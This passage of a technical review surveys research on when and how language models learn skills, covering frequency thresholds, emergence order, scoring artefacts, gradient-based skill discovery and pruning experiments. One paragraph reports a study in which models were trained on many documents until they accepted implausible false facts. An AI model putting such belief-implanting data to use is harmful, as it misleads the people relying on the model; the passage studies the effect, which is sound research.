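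This contradicts the claim that skills have separate learning times, at least while the shared machinery is forming. The machinery is not quite a strict prerequisite, because Zucchet and colleagues think a model can learn facts slowly without it. The machinery also fits the order of frequency, since the model uses it for every fact, which makes it more common than any single fact.

### Abrupt thresholds in mixed data

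Zucchet and colleagues trained their model only on biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text and varied r, the share of training tokens that came from biographies. They used the Pythia architecture in sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Model | Invented people | Almost no facts learned | Facts learned |
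|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 320,000 | r from 0.10 to 0.25 | steady improvement above r = 0.30 |
| 410 million parameters | 1.28 million | r from 0.1 to 0.3 | about 80% accuracy at r = 0.4 |

These models trained on 32 billion tokens, and training longer hardly helped below the threshold. With r = 0.2, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after 512 billion tokens, though by then it had trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

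This result rules out a fixed number of examples τ that is always enough to learn a fact. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, a smaller model learned many facts from fewer than 100 exposures each. A fact's share of the training text may matter more than its number of exposures. A person seen 100 times in Lu and Zhang's experiment took up about 6 of every million tokens, compared with about 0.6 for each person in the failed run with 3,000 exposures. The two studies also differ in model size, training length and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

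Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for room in the network. They assume that the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A·M^(−α), so a little extra capacity lowers it at the rate

A·α·M^(−(α+1))

Storing a fact with frequency f instead lowers the loss at a rate proportional to f. A model that uses its capacity in the best way should store the fact only if this is the larger gain, so the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

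f_min ∝ M^(−(α+1))

The quantization hypotheses predict the same relationship. A network with N parameters learns about N/c skills, and the last of these has a frequency proportional to N^(−(α+1)). The hypotheses also explain the sudden jump. Gu and colleagues made all the biographies equally common, so the facts are next to each other in the Q Sequence and become worth learning at almost the same point. The jump therefore results from the equal frequencies and does not show that each fact is a discrete unit.

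To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 people into 100 groups with power-law frequencies and found the most common group on which each model's accuracy fell below 80 per cent. The frequency of this group fell with model size as M^(−1.15). The loss on web text gave an α of 0.283, which predicts M^(−1.283). A tenfold increase in size lowered the threshold frequency about 14-fold, compared with a predicted 19-fold. The agreement is fairly good, given that the prediction did not use the facts.

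The formula assumes that the model has trained for long enough to use its capacity well, but the threshold also affects learning times. For r between 0.8 and 0.4, the number of steps that the 70-million-parameter model needed was roughly proportional to 1/r, as the step derivation assumes. Below r = 0.4, the number of steps rose much faster. At r = 0.25, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the results for r of at least 0.3. Learning time is therefore roughly proportional to 1/p_k only for facts far above the threshold.

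Small changes in frequency can have large effects near the threshold. With 1.28 million people in the data, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing at shares of 0.1 to 0.3. The researchers then removed some people so that the rest appeared more often. Keeping 62.5 per cent of them made no real difference, but keeping 56.25 per cent raised accuracy to about 40 per cent, even though each person appeared only 11 per cent more often than at 62.5 per cent. The researchers chose whom to keep at random, so the improvement can't be explained by the remaining people being easier to learn.

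Gu and colleagues also tested a computation, finding the slope between two points. They took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of this calculation, and mixed the result with web text. They saw similar jumps as they changed the share of this data or the size of the model. The experiment is valuable because almost all the other controlled experiments use facts that a model only has to memorise. The task is still very uniform, with whole-number coordinates between 0 and 99.

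Gu and colleagues studied real facts, which are harder to control, by testing models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on questions about subjects of varying popularity. They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. Within each family, the minimum popularity at which a model knew a fact generally fell as a power of model size. The researchers expect jumps to be less sudden in natural text, where facts and explanations differ in difficulty and so probably have different thresholds.

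### The same tasks in many models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* measures performance on 91 tasks at about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. The models come from four families and have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three of the tasks are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a capital city. The other 38 combine simple tasks, such as translating a Spanish word into English and then writing it backwards.

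A task was counted as having emerged when a model's accuracy on it first passed a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 80 per cent, the rank correlation between two models' orders of emergence averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and was never below 0.64. Copying emerged early, followed by changes of case, then plurals and other word forms, then translation and finally harder reasoning tasks. The order was similar even in models trained on quite different data mixtures. The correlation was 0.87 between Amber, which trained mainly on ordinary language, and Crystal, whose training data contained much more code.

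The researchers did not measure how often the training texts require each task, so the shared order is not direct evidence that frequency determines it. Similar task frequencies across those texts could produce this order, and Kandpal and colleagues found that the frequency rankings of facts were very similar across five large text collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. But each task is also roughly as difficult for one model as for another, which would produce a shared order too.

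Some of the agreement also comes from tasks that models never learn. The researchers put all of these together at the end of a model's order, so two models look similar if they fail at the same tasks. If 30 of the 91 tasks emerged in neither model and the orders of the other 61 were unrelated, the rank correlation would still be about 0.69. The list includes 14 tasks that combine reversal with something else, and most of them stayed near zero accuracy throughout training. If only those 14 never emerged, the same calculation gives about 0.39. The models therefore likely do agree on the order of the remaining tasks, but 0.81 probably overstates how much.

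The average correlation dropped to about 0.5 when emergence was instead defined as reaching 50 or 80 per cent of a model's own best accuracy on a task. The researchers suggest that a weak model can pass such a threshold without being able to do the task. This is plausible, but the drop may also arise because the new definition gives an emergence time even to tasks the model never learns to do well, which leaves far fewer tasks tied for last.

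Changing the definition of learning can reverse the order in which a model learns two tasks. In an invented example, a model's accuracy on task A rises to 45 per cent after 100 billion tokens and to 50 per cent after 300 billion, where it stays. Its accuracy on task B is 20 per cent after 100 billion tokens and 90 per cent after 300 billion. If learning a task means reaching 80 per cent accuracy, the model learns B and never learns A. If it means reaching 80 per cent of the model's best accuracy on that task, the model learns A first.

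The study also found that in 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its components. This is consistent with the components being prerequisites but doesn't establish that they are. The count includes cases where both emerged at the same checkpoint, and a combined task is often harder than its components, so it could emerge later without depending on them.

### Exceptions to the order of frequency

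In 19 of the remaining 22 cases, the combined task emerged before one of its components, and in the other three it emerged before both. If the model uses a component to do the combined task, that component must be at least as frequent as the task, so these cases look like frequent skills that the model learned late. Those three cases all involve finding the first letter of a text. The test of this component uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the combined tasks use single words, so the combined tasks may be easier.

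Models learn some apparently rare skills early. A model can copy a random string such as "gTpigTHK" long before it can do most other tasks, although that string probably appears nowhere in its training text. Copying is a common skill because it helps whenever a name, a phrase or a line of code recurs, so the string's frequency understates the skill's. The two frequencies are closer for facts, which is one reason researchers study facts so often.

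The exceptions among words are clearer, because Chang and Bergen could control for frequency. Among equally frequent words, the models learned longer ones earlier. Chang and Bergen suspect that short words are harder because they tend to have more meanings. The two models that predict each word only from those before it also learned nouns and words such as "of" and "the" later than verbs and adjectives of similar frequency. These effects are small compared with that of frequency, since adding all the other properties raised the explained variation by only about one percentage point.

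Models don't always learn frequent facts early or retain them. In the model that *LMEnt* describes, the percentage of newly learned facts was highest in the last 20,000 steps of training. BLOOM's smallest version, with 560 million parameters, answered fewer than a quarter of the questions that had more than 100,000 relevant documents. Gu and colleagues' threshold could explain this, because a small model can gain more from improving its general knowledge of language than from learning a fact, even one that appears often in its training data.

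Difficulty affects how much data a trained model needs to learn a new fact. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models needed more documents to accept false facts that were less plausible. When researchers cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 but kept the number of training steps fixed, one measure of belief in a very implausible fact fell from 80 to 50 per cent. The same kind of cut reduced belief in more plausible facts only a little. These models already had knowledge that contradicted what they were learning, so implausible facts may be easier to learn for a model trained from scratch.

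## Discovering skills from a language model's losses and gradients

Studies of learning order begin with words, facts or tasks chosen by researchers. They can show when a model learns a given skill, but not whether everything it learns divides into such skills. Researchers have tried to find out by using a model's losses and gradients to infer the skills that might explain them.

### Loss on single tokens

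Michaud and colleagues tried this in 2023 with seven Pythia models, which had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models had trained on a collection of text called the Pile. The researchers measured each model's loss on about 10 million tokens from a part of the Pile kept out of training, and plotted loss against model size for individual tokens.

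Some tokens improved at a single model size, as expected if they are monogenic (dependent on one skill), but most improved at several, as expected if they are polygenic (dependent on several skills). Suppose a token's loss starts at 2.5, and three skills lower it by 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. If networks learn these skills at 50 million, 300 million and 2 billion parameters, the loss falls from 2.5 to 1.5, then 0.8, then 0.4. With only seven model sizes, this looks like a steady decline, even though each skill appeared suddenly.

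The curves with a single drop are weaker evidence than they look. Neighbouring models differed in size by an average factor of about 2.6, so a drop that looks sudden could be spread over that whole range. Each size also had only one training run, and chance differences between runs can look like drops. If chance produced a convincing drop on one token in 100,000, 10 million tokens would contain about 100 examples. Michaud and colleagues presented their published curves as extreme cases and acknowledged that the sharp drops might be noise.

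### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Sudden improvements can also come from the way researchers score a model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so researchers can't predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these abilities improve gradually and seem to jump only because of the metric.

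Suppose an answer is m tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^m

A model gives a token with loss ℓ a probability of p = e^(−ℓ), so p rises smoothly when the loss falls smoothly, but raising p to a power distorts the curve. The numbers for five-token answers are as follows.

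| Loss per token | Probability that a token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.61 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.36 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 86% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 0.03 per cent will almost certainly score zero and appear to lack the ability.

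Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts the tokens that would have to change to make the answer correct, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other checks only whether the model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question the highest probability.

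This is a strong argument against inferring sudden learning from accuracy scores, but the scoring rule can't explain the drops in the token curves. Michaud and colleagues used cross-entropy, which changes continuously with the model's probability for the correct token. Each curve also follows a single token, so the score doesn't depend on getting every part of a long answer right.

A smooth fall in edit distance does not show that learning is gradual at every level. Edit distance is averaged over many sums, so it can fall smoothly even if the model learns each kind of sum suddenly. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think Schaeffer and colleagues had fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

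Noise could still explain the drops, and repeated training runs could test this. Michaud and colleagues suggested training several models of each size from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, and checking whether a token's mean loss falls smoothly as model size increases. But the mean could fall gradually even if the loss drops suddenly in every run, because some runs might learn a skill at 300 million parameters and others only at a billion. Comparing many runs at one intermediate size would be more informative. If the skill is discrete, the token's loss in most runs should be close to either the old level or the new one.

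### The problem with polygenic tokens

Even if the single drops are real, most tokens don't have them. Calling these tokens polygenic, meaning that each needs several skills, makes the theory too easy to defend, because any falling curve can be divided into drops. With seven model sizes, six drops are always enough to reproduce a falling curve exactly. If sharp curves count as evidence for discrete skills and gradual ones are explained as polygenic, no falling curve can count against the theory. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between monogenic and polygenic tokens assumes the first two hypotheses and that there may be no underlying discreteness. The curves that Wang and colleagues fitted to token losses during training can't show whether a gradual decline consists of several drops, because each curve allowed for only one.

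The theory is easier to refute if it also requires tokens to share skills. Tokens that need the same skill should then improve at the same time, and a fairly small number of skills should account for a much larger number of tokens. Testing this requires grouping tokens by skill without looking at when their losses fall, because groups chosen by that timing would improve together even if their tokens shared no skill.

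### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Michaud and colleagues looked for shared skills in the gradients of a trained model. If a model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, small changes to that mechanism's weights should affect both predictions, so the gradients of the two losses should point in similar directions. If it uses different mechanisms, the gradients should overlap very little. They called this method Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG) and applied it to the smallest Pythia model as follows.

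1. They chose 10,000 tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1, meaning that it gave the correct token a probability above 0.90. They left out tokens that completed a three-token sequence seen earlier in the same text, because the model could predict them by copying.
2. For each token i, they computed the gradient g_i of its loss with respect to the weights. They ignored the weights that represent the vocabulary and those that only rescale activity between layers.
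3. They divided each gradient by its length, so that only its direction mattered.
4. They compared every pair of tokens by angular similarity, 1 − arccos(ĝ_i·ĝ_j)/π, where ĝ is the gradient after division.
5. They sorted the tokens into groups with spectral clustering.

Angular similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. Suppose a model has three weights, and the gradients for three tokens are (3, 4, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 5). Each has length 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first two have a dot product of 0.96 and a similarity of 0.91. Each has a similarity of 0.5 with the third, because the third involves a different weight.

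Spectral clustering treats the tokens as points in a network, with the similarities as the strengths of the links between them. It looks for groups of tokens with strong links to each other and weaker links to the rest. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities to give each token a short list of coordinates, then groups tokens whose coordinates are close. The researcher has to choose the number of groups, which was 400 for the published examples.

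Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model had to continue a numerical sequence, so the rule was the same even though the correct numbers differed. Michaud and colleagues describe another in which it had to predict line breaks in text with a limited line length. Most groups consisted of predictions of the same token, usually for a consistent reason. In a model trained on simple children's stories, QDG found groups for predicting the comma after an opening phrase such as "One day", the start of a quotation, and a noun mentioned earlier in the story. Another group contained only predictions of "time" after "Once upon a". In a talk about the work, Michaud said that not all the groups were meaningful.

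These groups show that gradients contain information about what a model is doing, but they are poor evidence that skills are discrete. Spectral clustering puts every token in exactly one group, even if the similarities vary continuously. This in effect assumes that all the tokens are monogenic, which Michaud and colleagues think is probably unrealistic. They chose low-loss tokens partly because they expected more of them to be monogenic.

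### What the cluster sizes reveal about the power law

If each group corresponds to a skill, the number of tokens in it estimates the skill's use frequency. Michaud and colleagues used these estimates to test QH3, the hypothesis that use frequencies follow a power law. They measured a parameter exponent α of 0.083 for Pythia. If α has that value, p_k is proportional to k^(−1.083), so a plot of group size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08.

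The researchers didn't know the right number of groups, so they repeated the clustering with many different numbers and measured the slope of the outer edge, or envelope, of the resulting curves. Between the 100th and the 1,000th largest group, the slope was about −1.24. They estimated the error at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction.

This agreement is loose, because a slope between −1.04 and −1.44 corresponds to an α anywhere between 0.04 and 0.44. If α is also the parameter exponent, a tenfold increase in parameters could reduce the loss above the floor by 9 to 64 per cent. The range of α includes both the exponent for Pythia and the much larger one in the Chinchilla law.

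The groups were also very small. If 10,000 tokens fall into 1,000 groups with a slope of −1.08, the 100th group contains about 12 tokens and the 1,000th about one. Most groups also contain predictions of a single token, so their sizes may partly reflect Zipf's law for words, which has a slope near −1 whether or not skills exist.

The two measurements also involve different skills. The exponent of 0.083 describes how loss falls as models grow beyond 19 million parameters, so it depends on skills that the smallest model lacks. QDG used only tokens that this model already predicted well. The two measurements should agree only if a single power law covers both the skills the model has and those it lacks.

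Michaud and colleagues checked the method on multitask sparse parity, where they knew the right answer. They trained a network with 500 neurons on 500 tasks with frequencies proportional to k^(−1.4), then applied QDG to 10,000 examples the network had learned to solve. Gradients for the same task were clearly more similar, on average, than gradients for different tasks. But the cluster sizes gave a slope of about −1.1 instead of −1.4.

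The method therefore failed under nearly ideal conditions, with truly separate tasks and exactly one skill per example. Its error of 0.3 on the parity data is almost twice the gap of 0.16 between prediction and measurement on language. The errors go in opposite directions, since the slope was too shallow for parity and steeper than predicted for Pythia. If the clustering flattened both slopes equally, the true slope for language would be about −1.54, far from the predicted value. But there is no good reason to expect the same bias in both cases, so one can't use the parity error to correct the language slope.

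The estimated error of 0.2 comes from a second check, in which the researchers replaced gradients with random vectors scattered around 1,000 centres. With many dimensions and a lot of noise, the cluster sizes resembled those for Pythia. When the researchers varied the true slope between −0.8 and −1.5, the measured slope changed with it, but was off by around 0.2. Michaud and colleagues describe their language result as quite imprecise and QDG as neither very principled nor scalable. The language result is consistent with a power law of the predicted steepness, but the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference unless it was large.

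### Breakthroughs hidden in the average loss

QDG looks at a single finished model and allows each token only one skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, avoid both restrictions by dividing up the changes in each token's loss during training. Between two checkpoints, the weights θ move a short way in the space of all possible weights. If b is a direction of length 1 in that space, movement along b changes the loss on token x by approximately

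(b·∇ℓ_x)·(b·(θ_{t+1} − θ_t))

which is the slope of the loss along b multiplied by the distance moved. Suppose the slope is 2 and the weights move by −0.01, which lowers the loss by 0.02. If the slope along another direction is −1 and the weights move by −0.02, that movement raises the loss by 0.02. The token's total loss stays the same, and a plot of it shows no sign of either change.

The researchers call their method POLCA, short for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. At regular intervals in training, they look among the directions at right angles to those already found and add the one in which the average loss curves most sharply. They discard directions along which the mean loss rises over the whole run. For each remaining direction, they add up the changes in each token's loss along it over time, with a small correction for curvature, and group tokens whose curves have similar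 shapes. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups and leaves out tokens that fit no group. A token can belong to different groups along different directions, so the method can represent a polygenic token.

They first tried POLCA on a transformer with about 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require a carry. In 457 + 268, for example, 7 + 8 is 15, so the model has to add 1 in the tens column. They followed 5,000 output digits during training and checked whether any group consisted mostly of digits that needed a carry.

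| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a "hidden breakthrough" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss on each token | 52% | 0% |
| Changes due to single weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Grouping by total loss separated the digits by their position in the answer but did not separate the carries. For random numbers, nearly half of the tens and hundreds digits need a carry, so 51 per cent is close to what random groups would give. The best POLCA group consisted almost entirely of carries and contained 74 per cent of the relevant ones, not counting tokens that the clustering left out. POLCA searched along many directions, which gave it more chances to find a good group, but each group had at least 150 members, and random groups of that size would rarely contain more than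 60 per cent carries.

This is good evidence that the loss on one token can combine several things the model learns, as the idea of polygenic tokens implies. Predicting a tens digit with a carry requires both ordinary addition and the carry, and POLCA could separate the two where the total loss could not. The researchers already knew about carrying, but they used that knowledge only to label the groups, not to form them.

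The evidence that these parts appear suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues locate a breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if that point comes, on average, after step 1,000, when the total loss has levelled off. Even a very gradual curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so the 36 per cent measures how many groups changed late, not how abruptly they changed. The figure also depends heavily on which directions are used. With random directions, the group of carries was almost as pure, but there were hardly any late changes.

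A late change along one direction might not improve the model's predictions at that moment, because movement in other directions may cancel its effect. In this way, a hidden breakthrough differs from a skill that lowers the loss on its own examples when the network learns it.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a transformer with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One group consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Grouping by total loss found only the continuation of nouns split into several tokens. Because nouns and punctuation are common in any text, the count of 22 would be more informative with a comparison to random groups of tokens.

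The loss sometimes fell on one group of tokens while it rose on another. Along one direction, it fell on appositive noun phrases, which rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". It rose at the same times on similar phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. Rising losses were common. Before forming groups, the researchers removed every token whose loss rose along the direction in question, an average of 47 per cent of tokens in the addition task and 53 per cent in Wikipedia. They interpret this as a sign that a given direction is irrelevant to learning many examples. But a rising loss also suggests interference, which doesn't fit a simple additive loss in which each skill helps the examples that need it and has no effect on the rest.

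Both models were small, and the method needs frequent checkpoints and calculations of curvature that take a lot of compute. The researchers expect that directions requiring less compute would make it possible to study larger models. They also note that a single direction may combine several concepts, so even a neat group may not correspond to one indivisible skill.

### Recovering skills from a model that names numbers

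The second half of *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* tries to show that a list of skills can reproduce what a model does, which goes well beyond finding groups of examples. The model is a tiny transformer that writes numbers as English words, turning 346 into "three hundred forty six". It has three layers and 29,196 parameters, and was trained on only 300 numbers.

The researchers start from how much each training update helps each prediction. For a prediction e and a short interval of training t, they compute the priority

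P(e,t) ≈ Λ_t·(∇ℓ_e·∇L)

where ∇ℓ_e is the gradient for that prediction, ∇L is the gradient for the whole training set and Λ_t is the sum of the learning rates over the interval. To a first approximation, this is how much the updates in the interval lower the loss on e. They calculate it separately for each layer and then approximate the resulting table by a sum over candidate skills q:

P(e,t) ≈ Σ a_q(e)·ρ_q(t)

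The value a_q(e) is 1 if prediction e uses the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. One prediction can use several candidates. The curve ρ_q(t), which can't be negative, shows when the candidate was learned during training.

Suppose a candidate's curve over three intervals is (0, 4, 1). It fits a prediction with priorities (0, 3, 1) well, because subtracting the curve from those priorities reduces the sum of squared errors from 10 to 1. For a prediction with priorities (0, 1, 0), subtracting the curve would raise the error from 1 to 10, so its a_q is 0. The researchers add candidates one at a time and stop when the next would explain less than 3 per cent of the original squared error in its layer. This gave 13 candidates. Three were learned almost entirely in the first recorded interval, and most of the others between steps 250 and 1,500.

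The researchers then built a second network, the Q-model, in which each candidate is a small component that switches on for certain predictions. They trained it to imitate the transformer at 200 checkpoints. It has 10,432 parameters, about 36 per cent of the original number. When it predicts "forty" in the name of 346, five candidates switch on, but only three contribute to the output.

| On 300 numbers not used for training | Transformer | Q-model |
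|---|---|---|
| Single words correct, given the correct words before them | 93.1% | 86.3% |
| Whole names correct | 70.3% | 45.7% |

The two networks chose the same word 84.7 per cent of the time. The much larger gap for whole names is mostly due to the effect Schaeffer and colleagues describe. With five tokens per name and independent errors, the single-word scores would give whole-name scores of about 70 and 48 per cent. So the Q-model preserves much of the transformer's behaviour, but it isn't a faithful replacement.

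A more direct test of discreteness is how well the sum of on-or-off candidates approximates the priorities. On new predictions, the sum explained 53, 53 and 45 per cent of the squared variation in the three layers. An approximation with the same number of terms but without the on-or-off restriction explained 79, 75 and 78 per cent. The unrestricted version can also represent updates that make a prediction worse, which account for about a fifth of the total priority, so not all of the gap is due to discreteness. Still, treating skills as discrete and always helpful leaves out a substantial part of what happened during training, even on a task with simple, known rules.

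The researchers emphasise that the candidates' average learning curve has a correlation of 0.991 with the transformer's improvement on new numbers. This is weak evidence for the candidates, because the priorities are already estimates of how much each update lowers the loss. Two curves that rise throughout training also usually have a high correlation.

To interpret the components, the researchers looked for simple descriptions such as "the previous word was *hundred*" and tested them on new predictions using the F1 score, which is 1 if a description picks out exactly the cases in which a component is active. Of the 39 smaller units that produce the Q-model's output, 23 scored above 0.7. Only 6 of the 13 candidates themselves reached 0.7. One of the poorer descriptions was "emit value or 5-digit input", which does not sound like a single skill. No unit was a good match for handling zeros,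 and the transformer made many of its errors on numbers with zeros in the middle.

The candidates appeared in an order consistent with the paper's theory that demand and conditional complexity determine learning order. Candidates with more demand relative to their complexity appeared earlier, with rank correlations between −0.74 and −0.78. The researchers estimated complexity only roughly, from the number of groups of weights that took part in each candidate's updates, and all the correlations come from the same training run.

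The number of candidates also depends on the stopping rule. It rose from 13 to 22 when the threshold was lowered from 3 to 1 per cent. The number of groups in QDG similarly depends on the researcher's choice. A theory of indivisible skills needs a number of skills that doesn't depend on such choices. Without one, it is hard to say what the skills' frequencies are or whether they follow a power law.

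Deleting the messages that components send one another lowered the Q-model's accuracy by 8 percentage points, so the Q-model relies on these connections, but this is little evidence of whether the transformer has corresponding ones. The researchers say that applying the method to less structured tasks will require checking whether the same candidates appear in other training runs and whether interventions on the Q-model reflect mechanisms in the original network.

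## Whether skills occupy separate parts of a network

The Q-model is designed with a separate component for each candidate skill, but an ordinary network might spread each skill over weights that also serve other skills. Similar gradients suggest that two predictions share a mechanism, but removing part of the network and measuring which skills get worse tests this more directly.

### Ablation and pruning

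Ablation means disabling part of a trained network, usually by setting its weights to zero, and measuring how much the loss changes. To ablate a neuron, researchers zero its incoming weights, its outgoing weights and its bias (a constant added to its input). The neuron's ablation score for a skill is

s = |mean loss without the neuron − mean loss with it|

where both means are over examples that need the skill. Pruning uses these scores to shrink the network. Researchers rank the neurons by their scores for the skill they want to keep, then remove them one after another, starting with the lowest.

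In an invented example, two networks with four neurons have each learned skills A and B. The table gives the ablation scores.

| Neuron | First network, skill A | First network, skill B | Second network, skill A | Second network, skill B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

If skills have separate parts, removing everything that one skill does not use should leave that skill intact and destroy all the others. Pruning for skill A removes neurons 3 and 4 from both networks. In the first network, this leaves A intact and removes everything that B used. In the second, neuron 1 remains because A uses it, and it still performs part of B's computation.

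Ablation scores can mislead when neurons are redundant. If either of two neurons is enough for a skill, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero and pruning may remove both. A skill can also appear lost after pruning when the network still has most of the mechanism behind it. Researchers therefore often retrain a pruned network briefly. If a skill returns much faster than the network could have learned it from scratch, part of the mechanism probably survived.

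### Two unrelated families of parity tasks

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud and colleagues ran this test on composite parity tasks, whose answers combine the relevant bits of several component tasks. Each network learned two families of tasks that had no relevant bits in common. Each family had three component tasks, with three relevant bits each, and a composite task that depended on all nine bits.

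The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on all eight tasks, then pruned them to keep the first family's composite task. Accuracy on that task usually fell quickly as they removed neurons, but 1,000 more training steps on its examples restored the accuracy, even in networks that had lost many neurons. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch without its components, so some of the original mechanism must have survived the pruning.

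They then looked at the most heavily pruned networks that retraining could still restore to 98 per cent accuracy on the first composite task. In many of these networks, a little training also restored some performance on the second family's composite task. Before pruning, some neurons had high ablation scores for tasks in both families.

The overlap between the families varied considerably across the five random seeds and five network widths. In some networks, pruning for the first family permanently destroyed the second. Separation therefore depends on the individual network as well as on the skills. The results show that unrelated skills don't always occupy separate parts of a network, but not that they must overlap. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning method is simple and that a better one might separate the skills more cleanly.

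Pruning experiments on networks trained by trial and error give similarly uneven results. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026), most of the subnetworks extracted for grid-world tasks did better on their own task than on others, but one performed inconsistently.

### Pushing a skill into fewer neurons

Michaud and colleagues also tried to separate the two families by training with a group-lasso penalty. For a network whose neurons are the groups g, the penalty is

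R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θ_i²)

where θ_i is a single weight or bias. Each neuron contributes the length of its list of weights, and training minimises L + λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The group lasso penalty is lower when weights are concentrated in a few neurons. If one neuron has weights of 3 and 4 and a second has only zeros, the penalty is 5. If each neuron has one of the two non-zero weights, it is 3 + 4 = 7. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares, which is 25 in both cases. Its pull toward zero also weakens as weights shrink, whereas the group lasso pulls on a neuron's weights as a whole with constant strength until they reach zero. A neuron that contributes little to the task therefore tends to end up with all its weights at zero.

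The researchers trained the parity networks for another 10,000 steps on the first family's composite task, with λ = 0.001. This made the connections much sparser. They could then prune more neurons without losing the first task, and they could not recover the second family's composite task at any level of pruning.

This is good evidence that the first skill did not require the overlap, since the network could move it into fewer neurons and lose the rest. But the extra training included no examples from the second family, so it did not train the network to preserve those skills. The experiment does not show that one network would have kept both families in separate neurons if it had been trained on both.

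### Digit images and computer code

Michaud and colleagues next pruned a network that recognised handwritten digits, keeping only its ability to classify even ones. The original network had 2,400 hidden neurons and was 98.7 per cent accurate. The smaller networks had to reach 97 per cent on even digits. Small networks trained from scratch, or trained to imitate the large network's outputs, could not reliably reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. Pruned and retrained networks could be even smaller, so about 1 per cent of the original neurons were enough.

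The language experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and treated predicting Python code as the skill to keep. Computing every ablation score would have been too expensive, so the researchers estimated the scores from gradients:

ŝ_g = |Σ_{i∈g} θ_i·∂L/∂θ_i|

The researchers used the slopes of the loss at the current weights to estimate how much the loss would change if all of a neuron's weights went to zero. Removing the neurons with the lowest estimates quickly raised the loss on Python code, but further training on code could recover the lost performance. Training with the group lasso beforehand made pruning less harmful, though it slightly raised the loss. Recovery training worked even in networks that had lost 30, 63 or 80 per cent of their neurons after group lasso training.

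Random pruning eventually worked about as well as pruning by estimated scores. In one comparison, the researchers removed half the neurons and 20 per cent of the dimensions of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. After 5,365 steps of recovery training, the model pruned by estimated scores had returned to the original loss of about 1.3. The randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301. The model pruned by scores had started out better, but its advantage disappeared with training. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the features relevant to Python do not seem to sit in a distinct set of neurons, or at least not in one that their scores can identify.

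The qualification is important because the estimated scores were unreliable for part of the network. The researchers measured actual ablation scores on one batch of code and compared them with the estimates, both on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, so pruning those dimensions by estimated score was not very different from pruning them at random. Recovery training may also have rebuilt lost abilities, which is harder to rule out here than in the parity experiment.

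Neither experiment fully tests whether skills occupy separate parts of a network. The researchers did not measure how well the pruned networks recognised odd digits or predicted text other than Python, so they could not tell whether the unwanted skills had disappeared. Python is also a very broad skill, since code contains English words, arithmetic and brackets. A model could have separate parts for many small skills and still have no separate part for Python.

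### Why skills overlap

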